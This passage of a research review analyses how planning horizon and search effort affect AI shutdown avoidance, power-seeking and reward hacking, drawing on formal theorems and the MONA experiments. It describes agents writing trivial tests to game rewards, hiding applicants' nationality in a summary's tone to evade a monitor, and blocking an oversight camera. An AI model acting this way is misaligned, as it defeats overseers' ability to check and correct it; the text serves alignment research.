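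Suppose an agent with discount factor γ receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs, and someone may switch it off five steps from now. It can act now to reduce the chance of shutdown by 40 percentage points. The rewards at stake have a discounted value of γ⁵/(1 - γ), so the agent will sacrifice up to 0.4γ⁵/(1 - γ) in reward to do this, which is 0.025 at γ = 0.5, about 2.4 at γ = 0.9 and about 38 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a hard cutoff before the fifth step would sacrifice nothing. But if interfering requires no sacrifice, the agent with γ = 0.5 will interfere just as the agent with γ = 0.99 will. With discounting, a shorter horizon limits how much reward the agent will sacrifice to avoid shutdown, so it can prevent interference only if interfering requires a sacrifice.

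One proposed solution keeps agents patient but removes their preference for staying on. As Thorstad describes, Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent could give step 50 great weight when comparing two 50-step futures, yet have no preference between a 20-step future and a 50-step one. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the training came close to producing this behavior. Thorstad objects that the agents perform worse because they choose the length of the game at random, even when a longer game offers far more. If a short game held 1 coin and a long one 100, an agent that chose each half the time would average 50.5 coins instead of 100.

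### Objections to the theorems

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the power-seeking theorems. His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, concerns the step from avoiding shutdown to acquiring resources. The argument for catastrophic risk requires that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown, which explains why people might fail to stop such an agent but not why it would want that much power. Only their conjecture about resources would support that claim. They define a powerful agent as one well placed to achieve its goals, and Thorstad points out that those goals could be to benefit humanity or to drink green tea.

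His second objection, threat durability, targets the counting of states. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. With 1,000 states in Dreamland and 10 rooms outside, the 2019 counting rule for γ near 1 implies that about 99% of goals favour Dreamland. If the rule holds, designers can easily remove the threat. But if the agent would recognise that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them about equally, the number of states in a region no longer predicts whether the agent will go there, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state also fails.

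Thorstad's third objection is that shuffled versions of an agent's goals don't motivate it. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less acts on those values, even though most ways of shuffling them would favour staying on. The shuffled versions matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad's own values, for example, rank helping an old lady across the street far above robbing her, and he doesn't think it mere luck that he lacks the reverse ranking.

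Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, acknowledging that designers try to write good reward functions and that some goals are more likely than others. But they warn that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add a model of training to the theory. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with optimal behaviour in training, and show that in some new situations, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most of these functions if γ is high enough. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the equal-likelihood assumption, because an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. His objection seems strong for systems trained on a broad range of human text.

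These criticisms weaken estimates of how many agents would resist shutdown, but they matter less for claims about how the horizon affects a given agent. In the three-state example, the goal stays fixed and only γ changes, so the result doesn't depend on how likely other goals are.

Thorstad's objection to Thornley is that people usually ask an agent to shut down before they press a button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that staying on would cause harm, and an agent that takes it seriously may come to prefer shutdown. An agent that cares about human wishes may also object to resisting a request as such, which violates the sixth assumption. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thorstad replies that such training is needed only if agents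 would otherwise ignore emphatic requests. Patience could strengthen an agent's reasons to resist shutdown or to accept it, since a patient agent gives more weight to both distant reward and distant harm. If a request convinces the agent that staying on would do damage years later, a longer horizon gives it a stronger reason to shut down.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the link between power and goals. He measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to outcomes. If one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the first. If an option widens the range in every direction, as extra money might, practically every agent will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

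But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank all options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 25%, leaving the rest at about 8% each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the others perfect does better with the first option, which has an expected value of 1, than with the second, which has 0.92. An agent that wants only one outcome does better with the second option, which gives that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. Ranking either option as more powerful would therefore fail to predict one of these choices.

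Tarsney thinks most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That chance would attract agents with most goals, unless they had to sacrifice too much to pursue it or could already expect a very good outcome without it. His agents care only about final outcomes and do not discount, so a long delay in gaining power doesn't make it less attractive to them. For an agent with a short horizon, even near-absolute power would lose its appeal if it took long enough to gain.

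### What the theorems assume about search

None of these theorems covers tampering with evaluation. Turner and colleagues' model assigns reward directly to states, so the agent has no separate measurement of reward to exploit.

The theorems also cannot show how planning horizon compares with search effort, because they mostly assume that the agent finds its best policy. With ten states and four actions in each, an agent has 4^10 possible policies, or about a million, and Turner and colleagues' agent always picks the best one. Tarsney's agents likewise choose the best available strategy. In the worked example, such agents would never miss a profitable acquisition. Changing γ therefore shows the effect of horizon when search is at its maximum, but not what a long-horizon agent would do with little search.

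Thornley assumes less, since his agent only has to compare three actions using its own beliefs, which may be wrong. But those actions already include interfering with the button, which a real agent that searches lightly might never think of. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later proved related results for agents that do not optimize fully.

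## What formal results say about search effort

Unlike the theorems on horizon, results on search effort describe how an agent's chosen plan changes as it compares more candidates using a given score. The score may count consequences one step or a thousand steps ahead, so these results alone don't show how horizon matters. They do allow for errors in the score, and any estimate of a plan's value will sometimes be wrong.

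### Selecting by a score that may be wrong

Best-of-N is the simplest case. If the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 is on average 3.24 above it, so a hundred times as much search only about doubles the gain in score.

Selection also moves an agent away from its usual behaviour, and researchers measure the distance by KL divergence. They take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each outcome, and average this over the outcomes that selection produces. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence for best-of-N is at most log N - (N - 1)/N, which is 1.40 at N = 10 and 5.91 at N = 1,000. Many papers had given this formula as the exact value. The paper's counterexample is a model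 with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N is. The formula is nearly exact when the N draws are very unlikely to include repeats, as with long texts.

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate picked by best-of-10 has a score of 2.18 on average, and the one picked by best-of-1,000 has a score of 4.58. In both cases, half of the average score is error. As N grows, the true value of the chosen candidate still rises, but the score overstates it by more and more. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the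 item is worth.

More search makes results worse when the highest scores come mostly from error. Suppose ordinary candidates have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score measures them correctly. One candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that scores higher than every ordinary candidate but has a true value of -10.

| Candidates (N) | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true value of the choice |
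|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | -0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.42 |
| 35 | 3.4% | 1.69 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63% | -5.1 |

The agent does best with about 35 candidates, a point Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold. In their theorem, the average true value either moves in one direction as the number of candidates N grows or changes direction exactly once. They state this for any bounded true value, which is too broad, but it holds for best-of-N if true value itself changes direction at most once as the score rises.

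Suppose instead that, ranked by score, the bottom 90% of candidates are worth 1, the next 9.9% are worth 0, the next 0.099% are worth 1, and the top 0.001% are worth 0. The highest-scoring of N candidates then has an average true value of 0.90 at N = 1, 0.09 at N = 100, 0.90 at N = 10,000 and almost 0 at N = 1,000,000. Engineers who saw the value rise between N = 100 and N = 10,000 would have no warning that it later falls to almost 0.

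Designers often add a safety filter before the selection step. The system draws N answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer left. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the filter sometimes accepts unsafe answers. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. These figures follow from the discovery formula in the worked example.

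More generally, an error with probability ε can dominate once N is a few times 1/ε. Wachi and colleagues construct cases where this happens even as the average errors of both the filter and the score shrink to zero with ε. High average accuracy therefore does not prevent rare errors from dominating under heavy search. The effect of a larger N depends on whether safe or unsafe answers are more common among the highest scores. If safe answers are more common there, a larger N can make unsafe answers less likely to be selected.

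### How much harm selection can add

However wrong the score is, the expected harm of best-of-N is at most N times the expected harm of one unselected plan. Best-of-N can return a plan only if at least one of its N draws produced it, so if a single draw produces the plan with probability p, best-of-N returns it with probability at most Np. Multiplying this probability bound by each plan's harm and summing over all plans gives the bound on expected harm.

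The limit assumes harm is never negative, so benefits cannot cancel it. It also becomes useless when N is large enough. If a plan drawn without selection has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, the limit is 1% for best-of-10 and 100% for best-of-1,000.

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that best-of-N returns a given plan. It is F^N - G^N, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the plan and G is the probability that it scores strictly lower. Search therefore makes a harmful plan more common only if the plan scores highly. A plan with a 0.1% chance of being drawn and the highest possible score is returned with probability 0.996% at N = 10, almost ten times higher. If the same plan scored in the middle of the range, its probability would fall to about 0.002%.

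Jessica Taylor's quantilizer builds a similar limit into its design. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the expected harm from a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

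Taylor proved that quantilizers are the best strategy among those that limit how many times more likely an action can become than under the base distribution. If scores are normally distributed, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-10, which has the same tenfold limit, averages 1.54. But the quantilizer is no safer than best-of-N under the same limit. If an exploit makes up 0.1% of the base distribution and has the highest score, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 picks it every time, while best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time. A larger q reduces this risk by weakening selection.

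A quantilizer also depends heavily on its base distribution. MIRI suggests that it would be less likely to seize resources if the base distribution gave such actions low probability. This protection is weak if the people it imitates routinely acquire money and access. According to the summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

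Wachi and colleagues prove a related limit for systems with a safety filter. Suppose 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe, and selection makes the answers it returns, on average, twice as likely as they were before. The chance of returning an unsafe answer then cannot exceed about 11%, however many candidates the system draws. Limiting how much selection raises the likelihood of answers cannot reduce this chance to zero, because some unsafe answers have already passed the filter.

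### Where the length of the plan enters

Each of these limits is a multiple of the harm expected from an unselected plan, which depends on how long and consequential the plan is. If each step of an unselected plan has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm, a 10-step plan has about a 0.1% chance and a 1,000-step plan about 9.5%. Best-of-100 selection can multiply these chances by up to 100, so the limit is about 10% for the short plan but above 100%, and therefore meaningless, for the long one.

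The limit of N also assumes that the agent draws whole plans and selects once, but many agents select again at every step. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) analyses a controller that starts from a safe policy and learns a new one for a particular task. If the new policy never makes an action more than α times as likely as the safe policy does, the chance of a safety violation over T steps grows by a factor of at most α^T. At α = 1.1, this bound is 2.6 for 10 steps and about 13,800 for 100 steps. An agent that uses best-of-10 at every step has α = 10, so the bound reaches a million after six steps.

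Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be very conservative for long episodes, because it covers cases where harm requires a particular action at every step and selection favours that action each time. If a single bad action is enough to cause harm, and a single draw produces one with probability at most p in any situation, the total chance of harm over T steps is at most TNp, which grows far more slowly than the original bound.

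The distinction between single-step and multi-step reward hacking therefore matters here. Take the coding agent that first gets permission to edit the tests and later edits them. Suppose a single draw produces each of these actions with a probability of 0.1% when it is available. Without selection, the agent does both with a probability of one in a million. What best-of-10 at each step does to that figure depends on what the score counts:

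| What the score does | Chance of both actions |
|---|---|
| No selection | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ranks both actions highest, because it counts the later payoff | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Counts only the present step, and cannot tell the permission request from ordinary work | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Counts only the present step, and ranks the permission request in the middle | about 1 in 5,000,000 |

Search makes the two-step hack a hundred times as likely when the horizon is long. With a short horizon, search selects against the preparatory step if ordinary work scores better, so the hack becomes rarer than with no search. A short horizon doesn't guarantee this, however, because if requesting permission doesn't lower its score, the agent may request it by chance, and search then helps it exploit the permission. An operator who relies on a short horizon would therefore still need to control what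 permissions the agent can gain by accident.

### Whether power-seeking needs strong search

An agent can tend to seek power without searching hard for the best outcome. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the earlier theorems to weaker decision rules. A rule is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose every goal that makes a rule favour set A can be shuffled in n ways that make the rule favour set B, and different starting goals never produce the same shuffled goal. Then at least n times as many shuffled goals lead to B as to A.

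One example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three final outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. An optimal agent survives under two-thirds of them, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive.

The theorem also covers a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes above a threshold, and a noisy chooser, which usually prefers better outcomes. It covers agents that take the best of k random outcomes, quantilizers, and even agents that pick the worst outcome. The table gives the chance of survival under several rules. Turner and Tadepalli calculate the figures for the satisficer and the noisy chooser, and the others follow from the definitions.

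| Decision rule | Death has the highest value | Death has the middle value | Death has the lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Best of 2 draws | 44% | 67% | 89% | 67% |
| Satisficer with a threshold of 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Best of 10 draws | 2% | 98% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| Noisy chooser | 1% | 99% | nearly 100% | 67% |
| Optimal choice | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

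The average is the same in every row. Stronger selection makes the agent's choice depend more on its goal, but it doesn't make survival more common across all orders. Thorstad's objection to counting shuffled goals applies here too, since training may not make all the orders equally likely. For example, if designers could reliably give death the highest value, stronger selection would make Pac-Man easier to switch off.

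However, these rules choose among final outcomes, so they assume that the agent can reach whichever outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this by contrasting driving to a randomly chosen destination with turning the steering wheel at random. Their example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can take five actions at the start. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder kills the player. A rule that picks the action with the highest immediate reward will choose one of the four fatal actions under about four-fifths of reward functions. A rule that chooses among distant outcomes will tend to climb down, because far more outcomes are available to a living player. In this example, the tendency to survive comes from the longer planning horizon.

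Search still determines which distant outcomes the agent can reach. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, cannot train an agent to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards are assigned to the game's items, so it is not retargetable towards leaving. If an algorithm can train an agent to explore three more rooms, the agent will leave to fetch a sword from one of them when the sword is worth more than the key in the first room, and stay when the key is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable for this reason, though they call this speculation. An agent therefore needs enough search to find a route to power, but once it has found one, it can still tend to take that route even if it doesn't reliably choose the best outcome.

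### How much search a long horizon needs

In the worst case described by Laidlaw and colleagues, only one sequence of actions earns a reward. To have an even chance of finding it, an agent with A actions to choose from at each of T steps must try about half of the A^T possible sequences, which takes about T × A^T/2 steps of experience. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences, and the agent needs about 5.2 million steps of experience. Doubling the horizon to 20 steps raises this to about 11 trillion.

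Most tasks give the agent more information to guide its search. For these, Laidlaw and colleagues replace T in the exponent with the effective horizon H, their measure of how much search a task requires. Their algorithm needs T² × A^H steps. With 4 actions (A), 10 steps per episode (T) and H = 2, that is 1,600 steps instead of 5.2 million.

They compare three kinds of task to show what makes H large:

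- If only one full sequence earns a reward, H is about as long as the task itself.
- If every correct action earns a reward at once, H stays small and hardly grows with the length of the task.
- If the agent earns those same rewards but receives them all at the end, H stays just as small.

In the last case, the rewards arrive only at the end, but shallow search is enough because random continuations reach them. A long delay therefore doesn't by itself require heavy search. For the 50-step version of Freeway, H is at most 10.2.

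The measure also matches how real algorithms perform. The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, on their 155 test environments. Within 5 million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments where one-step choices based on random play are optimal, but in only 15 of the other 51. Among the environments that PPO solved, the number of steps it needed had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the prediction based on H, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The measure leaves out generalisation, so it can overstate how much search an agent needs if what it learns in one situation carries over to another.

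The same reasoning suggests which resource acquisitions an agent could find with light search, although none of the 155 environments measures resource acquisition. Suppose an agent has 4 actions per step and an acquisition requires 3 particular actions in a row. After the correct first action, one random continuation in 16 completes the acquisition, so the agent would probably find it by sampling a few dozen. If the acquisition requires 10 particular actions, only one continuation in 262,144 completes it.

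These odds apply to an agent that continues at random. Laidlaw and colleagues also replaced random play with policies learned from human data or similar environments, and reported that the effective horizon predicts how much this helps. A language model that has read how administrators obtain server access would start with continuations much better than random, so it might find a ten-step acquisition with very little search.

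## Experiments that change the horizon

Theorems about horizon mostly assume an agent that already follows the best policy for its goal. A trained agent has to learn its policy, and only experiments can show whether a shorter horizon changes what it learns. The most direct experiments are in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), where researchers at Google DeepMind trained the same models on the same rewards with different optimization horizons.

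### What each agent maximizes

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose, at every step, the action that maximizes

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

up to the end of the episode, which is one attempt at the task. MONA trains the agent to maximize

R₁ + F₁

where F₁ is the approval, an overseer's forecast of how much the present action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a hand-written formula, but must make the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. An agent trained with no approval at all maximizes R₁ alone, which is the same as setting γ to 0.

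A version between these two methods counts reward over the next M steps and ignores everything after that, apart from the approval. It is MONA when M = 1 and ordinary training when M equals the length of the episode.

The paper's main theorem identifies which later events each agent has an incentive to control. It uses a diagram with arrows from each action to the state it affects, from each state to the next, and from each state to its reward. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its present action, through that thing, to a quantity it maximizes. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward until the episode ends. Under MONA, they run only through the state the action immediately affects, its reward and its approval. The action still influences later states, but those states don't add to what the agent maximizes now.

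The theorem covers resources and shutdown, although it doesn't mention them. A state where the agent has more money, or is still running after someone tried to switch it off, is a later state like any other, so a MONA agent has no incentive to reach it for the reward available there. The agent can still gain by influencing the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. And if the overseer thinks a second server would help with the job, the agent immediately earns approval for acquiring one.

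The researchers also prove that an agent with an optimization horizon of one step can act as if it had a long one. If the overseer's approval equals the total future reward that the best possible policy would earn, the MONA agent's choices are optimal over the whole episode. If the reward is flawed, those choices may include exploiting the flaw. MONA therefore prevents multi-step hacks only if the overseer's forecast assigns no value to the steps that set them up.

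### Writing tests and judging loans

In the first experiment, an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, which a second copy of the model graded for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty of 0.002 per character.

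Suppose the grader gives its full score of 0.1 to both a set of ten varied tests and a set of ten copies of one easy test. If the program passes 60% of the varied tests and all of the easy ones, the varied set earns a total of 0.7 and the easy set earns 1.1, before the length penalty. Ordinary training passes this difference back to the test-writing step and reinforces writing the easy tests. MONA gives the test-writing step 0.1 in both cases, so training doesn't favor either set.

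After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sort also made the program eight characters shorter, which raised the reward by 0.016, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests.

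The researchers confirmed that both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA's advantage did not depend on its agent failing to find them. In the terms of the worked example, the short-horizon agent found the profitable plan and did not adopt it. The result is harder to generalise because the underlying model was already good at such problems, and the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

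In the second experiment, the agent first summarised a loan application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The agent then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary, receiving a reward of 1 for a correct decision and -1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that comparing income with expenses gave the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality gave it every time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4.

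The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. When two applicants had the same finances, it described the Welsh one, whom it should accept, more favourably than the English one, whom it should reject. To check that nationality caused the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, so the correct answer stayed the same. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4. The researchers ran each method five times.

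A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agent to hide nationality. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

Both experiments compare horizons fairly cleanly, since the two methods used the same model and rewards. But each episode has only two steps, so the optimization horizon can only be one or two. The experiments measure reward hacking, and neither task involves anything for the agent to acquire or a shutdown for it to avoid.

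A longer horizon did not always lead to a multi-step strategy. In one experiment, which the researchers call inconclusive, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had the higher spending limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both could gain by taking turns to win at a very low price. Under ordinary training, the agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their limits in the size of their opening bids, and their rewards briefly rose. But they settled on bidding up to their limits, as agents did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up, which had much longer episodes and two agents learning at once. A long optimization horizon lets training reinforce a multi-step strategy, but the learning algorithm still has to find that strategy and keep using it.

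### A camera the agent can block

The third environment is simple enough to test many horizons. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode lasts at most 50 steps. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but the agent can block the camera's line of sight with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

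Over a full episode, tampering always pays if the agent has time to do it. The second box adds 1, and even 50 steps cost only 0.5. With a shorter horizon, the choice depends on how long each plan takes. Suppose the agent can push in one box at step 6, or block the camera first and push in the boxes at steps 14 and 18. Without any approval, it would count the following rewards:

| Optimization horizon | Push in one box | Block the camera, then push in both | Best choice |
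|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | -0.03 | -0.03 | no preference |
| 10 steps | 0.94 | -0.10 | one box |
| 18 steps | 0.94 | 1.82 | block the camera |

The step counts are assumed, but the researchers found the same progression when they varied the horizon from one step to the full episode. At the shortest horizons, an agent without good approval often failed the task. At intermediate horizons it did what the designers wanted, and at long horizons it blocked the camera. The horizons at which its behavior changed differed between starting positions, so the share of positions from which the agent tampered rose with the horizon.

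These horizons are hard cutoffs, and discounting would again be less strict. In the example above, ignoring the per-step penalty, a discounting agent would block the camera at any γ above about 0.93. That γ corresponds to a horizon of roughly 15 steps, but the hack takes 18.

In this experiment, the researchers computed the agent's actions with value iteration rather than having it learn by trial and error. Value iteration works backwards from the end of the horizon to find the best action in every state. For each horizon, it gives the same answer as comparing every possible sequence of moves. The agent with a one-step horizon is therefore a direct test of a short horizon with exhaustive search, and it did not block the camera.

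This supports the claim that extra search cannot make a short-horizon agent adopt a plan whose reward comes only later. It is much weaker evidence that such an agent is safe overall. The grid contains no harmful single-step exploit for exhaustive search to find. Searching every move on a small grid also covers far fewer options than searching through possible computer programs. The agent also had help, because its approval came from a policy the researchers had computed for the task they really wanted, which included a penalty for the second box.

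Without the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all. But it tampered less than an agent whose approval contained a lot of random error, perhaps because random errors sometimes made the positions that lead to tampering look attractive. When the approval contained moderate error, the agent still performed well without tampering over a range of horizons.

The safe range also depended on how hard the hack was. In a version with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer its horizon could be before it started to tamper. In practice, designers won't know the length of the shortest hack, so the researchers advise a conservative guess.

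Even a correct guess is no guarantee, because an agent may take the early steps of a longer hack for other reasons, like the coding agent that gets permission to edit the tests by chance. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than an agent that deliberately plans the whole hack, since few long hacks should have early steps that are worth taking on their own. That seems plausible for elaborate real-world schemes, but less so for acquiring access, which an agent may do during ordinary work.

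They repeated the gridworld experiment with PPO, which learns from sampled episodes and so does not search exhaustively. Ordinary PPO learned to block the camera, and PPO with MONA learned to push in a single box. They then started MONA training from a policy that always tampered. The agent unlearned the tampering in about as many steps as it had needed to learn the task from scratch. Because this agent already knew how to tamper, MONA must have changed what training rewarded, not merely which strategies the agent found.

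Because the sweep uses exact solutions at every horizon, it shows the effect of horizon only when search is complete, as do the theorems of Turner and colleagues. It doesn't test an agent with a long horizon and very little search. Ordinary PPO comes closer to that case, but it trained for about a million steps, which gave it plenty of opportunity to find the hack.

### Hacks that a short horizon did not stop

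MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the test-writing experiment, the agent sees its tests when it writes the program, so it can write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. This needs no preparation in the first step, and the reward arrives immediately. The length penalty may have discouraged it, since a 200-character list of answers would lower the reward by 0.4, but the optimization horizon did not. The researchers also give the example of flattery, where a chatbot picks the reply that matches the user's beliefs instead of the true one.

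The designer decides how much a single step can contain. In the two language-model experiments, one step was a complete response. In the test-writing task, a response could run to 4,096 tokens, long enough for a model to draft a program and compare alternatives. A one-step optimization horizon therefore leaves a lot of room for search within the step. The researchers recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and smaller than any step that could do unacceptable damage by itself. They think keeping steps short enough may be a strong constraint for superhuman systems, but they can't say how strong.

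Multi-step hacking also came back when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting score as the approval. This moved the later reward into the present step. The agent still had a one-step horizon, but it learned to convey nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to tone as well. Changing the applicant's nationality again changed the decisions.

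*MONA* ranks six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | No credit for plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Credit only for benefits the overseer can see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee that a hack will score well, and so endorse it |
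| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Much the same incentives as ordinary training, except for anything the simulator leaves out |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | Equivalent to ordinary training |

The main language-model experiments used the second method, and the failed variant of the loan task resembles the fourth. The third could also go wrong in the loan task, because traders in a prediction market might notice the slant in a summary, correctly predict that the agent will score highly, and lead an unsuspecting overseer to approve it.

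The ranking also explains why MONA may reduce performance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game of Go against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer forecasting the value of that move would probably have given it a low score, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In January 2025, the researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of that time, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

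### Replacing the perfect overseer

The gridworld's approval came from an exact calculation of the right behaviour, which no real overseer could supply. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace this calculation with an overseer that learns from examples. He first analysed the data that Google DeepMind had released from its PPO experiments. By the end of ordinary training, the agent tampered in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. These figures quantify the original result but don't independently replicate it, because they come from the original runs.

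For the learned overseer, Heath trained two classifiers on recorded behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action is part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is part of a hack. An action's approval is the first estimate minus the second.

The best agent trained this way had an optimization horizon of one step. It never tampered in the recorded results, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of cases, which implies that it failed the task in most of the others. Heath trained it with PPO for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most of his configurations only once. He warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the lack of tampering may reflect too little training. None of his learned-overseer runs, which included horizons of one and four steps, returned to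 heavy tampering, but the same warning applies to all of them.

Another weakness of his classifiers is that they can detect a hack only if it resembles those in their training data, so an agent that optimizes their scores for long enough may find actions that they misclassify. With a one-step horizon, this would be single-step hacking of the overseer, which MONA does not prevent. Longer training could therefore restore the agent's ability to do the task or bring back tampering, and the pilot runs don't show which.

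### Discount factors for language-model agents

The two-step experiments are short compared with the tasks of current language-model agents, which may take dozens of actions to complete. Researchers have started to vary the discount factor for these agents, usually to make them more efficient.

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the agent finds out whether the number is higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. With lower discount factors, the agent learned to finish in fewer turns, closer to the number that binary search needs.

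This can happen because the agent can't win without reaching the end, so discounting gives it a reason to get there sooner, even though a good first guess helps only several turns later and a lower discount factor gives later rewards less weight. If a correct guess earns a reward of 1, then at γ = 0.9 finishing on turn 6 is worth 0.59 and finishing on turn 12 is worth 0.31, while at γ = 1 both are worth 1. In tasks with a single reward at the end, lowering γ can therefore make an agent hurry without making it indifferent to the result. Such an agent would skip a slow acquisition that isn't needed, but it would still have a reason to make one that speeds up the task.

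Liu and colleagues also point out that GRPO, a common training method, rules out discounting. GRPO compares several complete attempts at the same task and gives every step in an attempt the same credit. When researchers apply it to tasks with many turns, they usually treat the whole interaction as one action, which fixes γ at 1. Language-model agents trained this way have an optimization horizon as long as the episode, whether or not anyone chose GRPO for that reason.

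Hua, Yue and Ren (2026), in *Learning to Explore*, varied γ for agents that can explore before they commit to a final action. The agents did household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), shopped online (WebShop), and operated a phone (AndroidWorld) and a desktop computer (OSWorld). The table shows the average number of steps the agents took.

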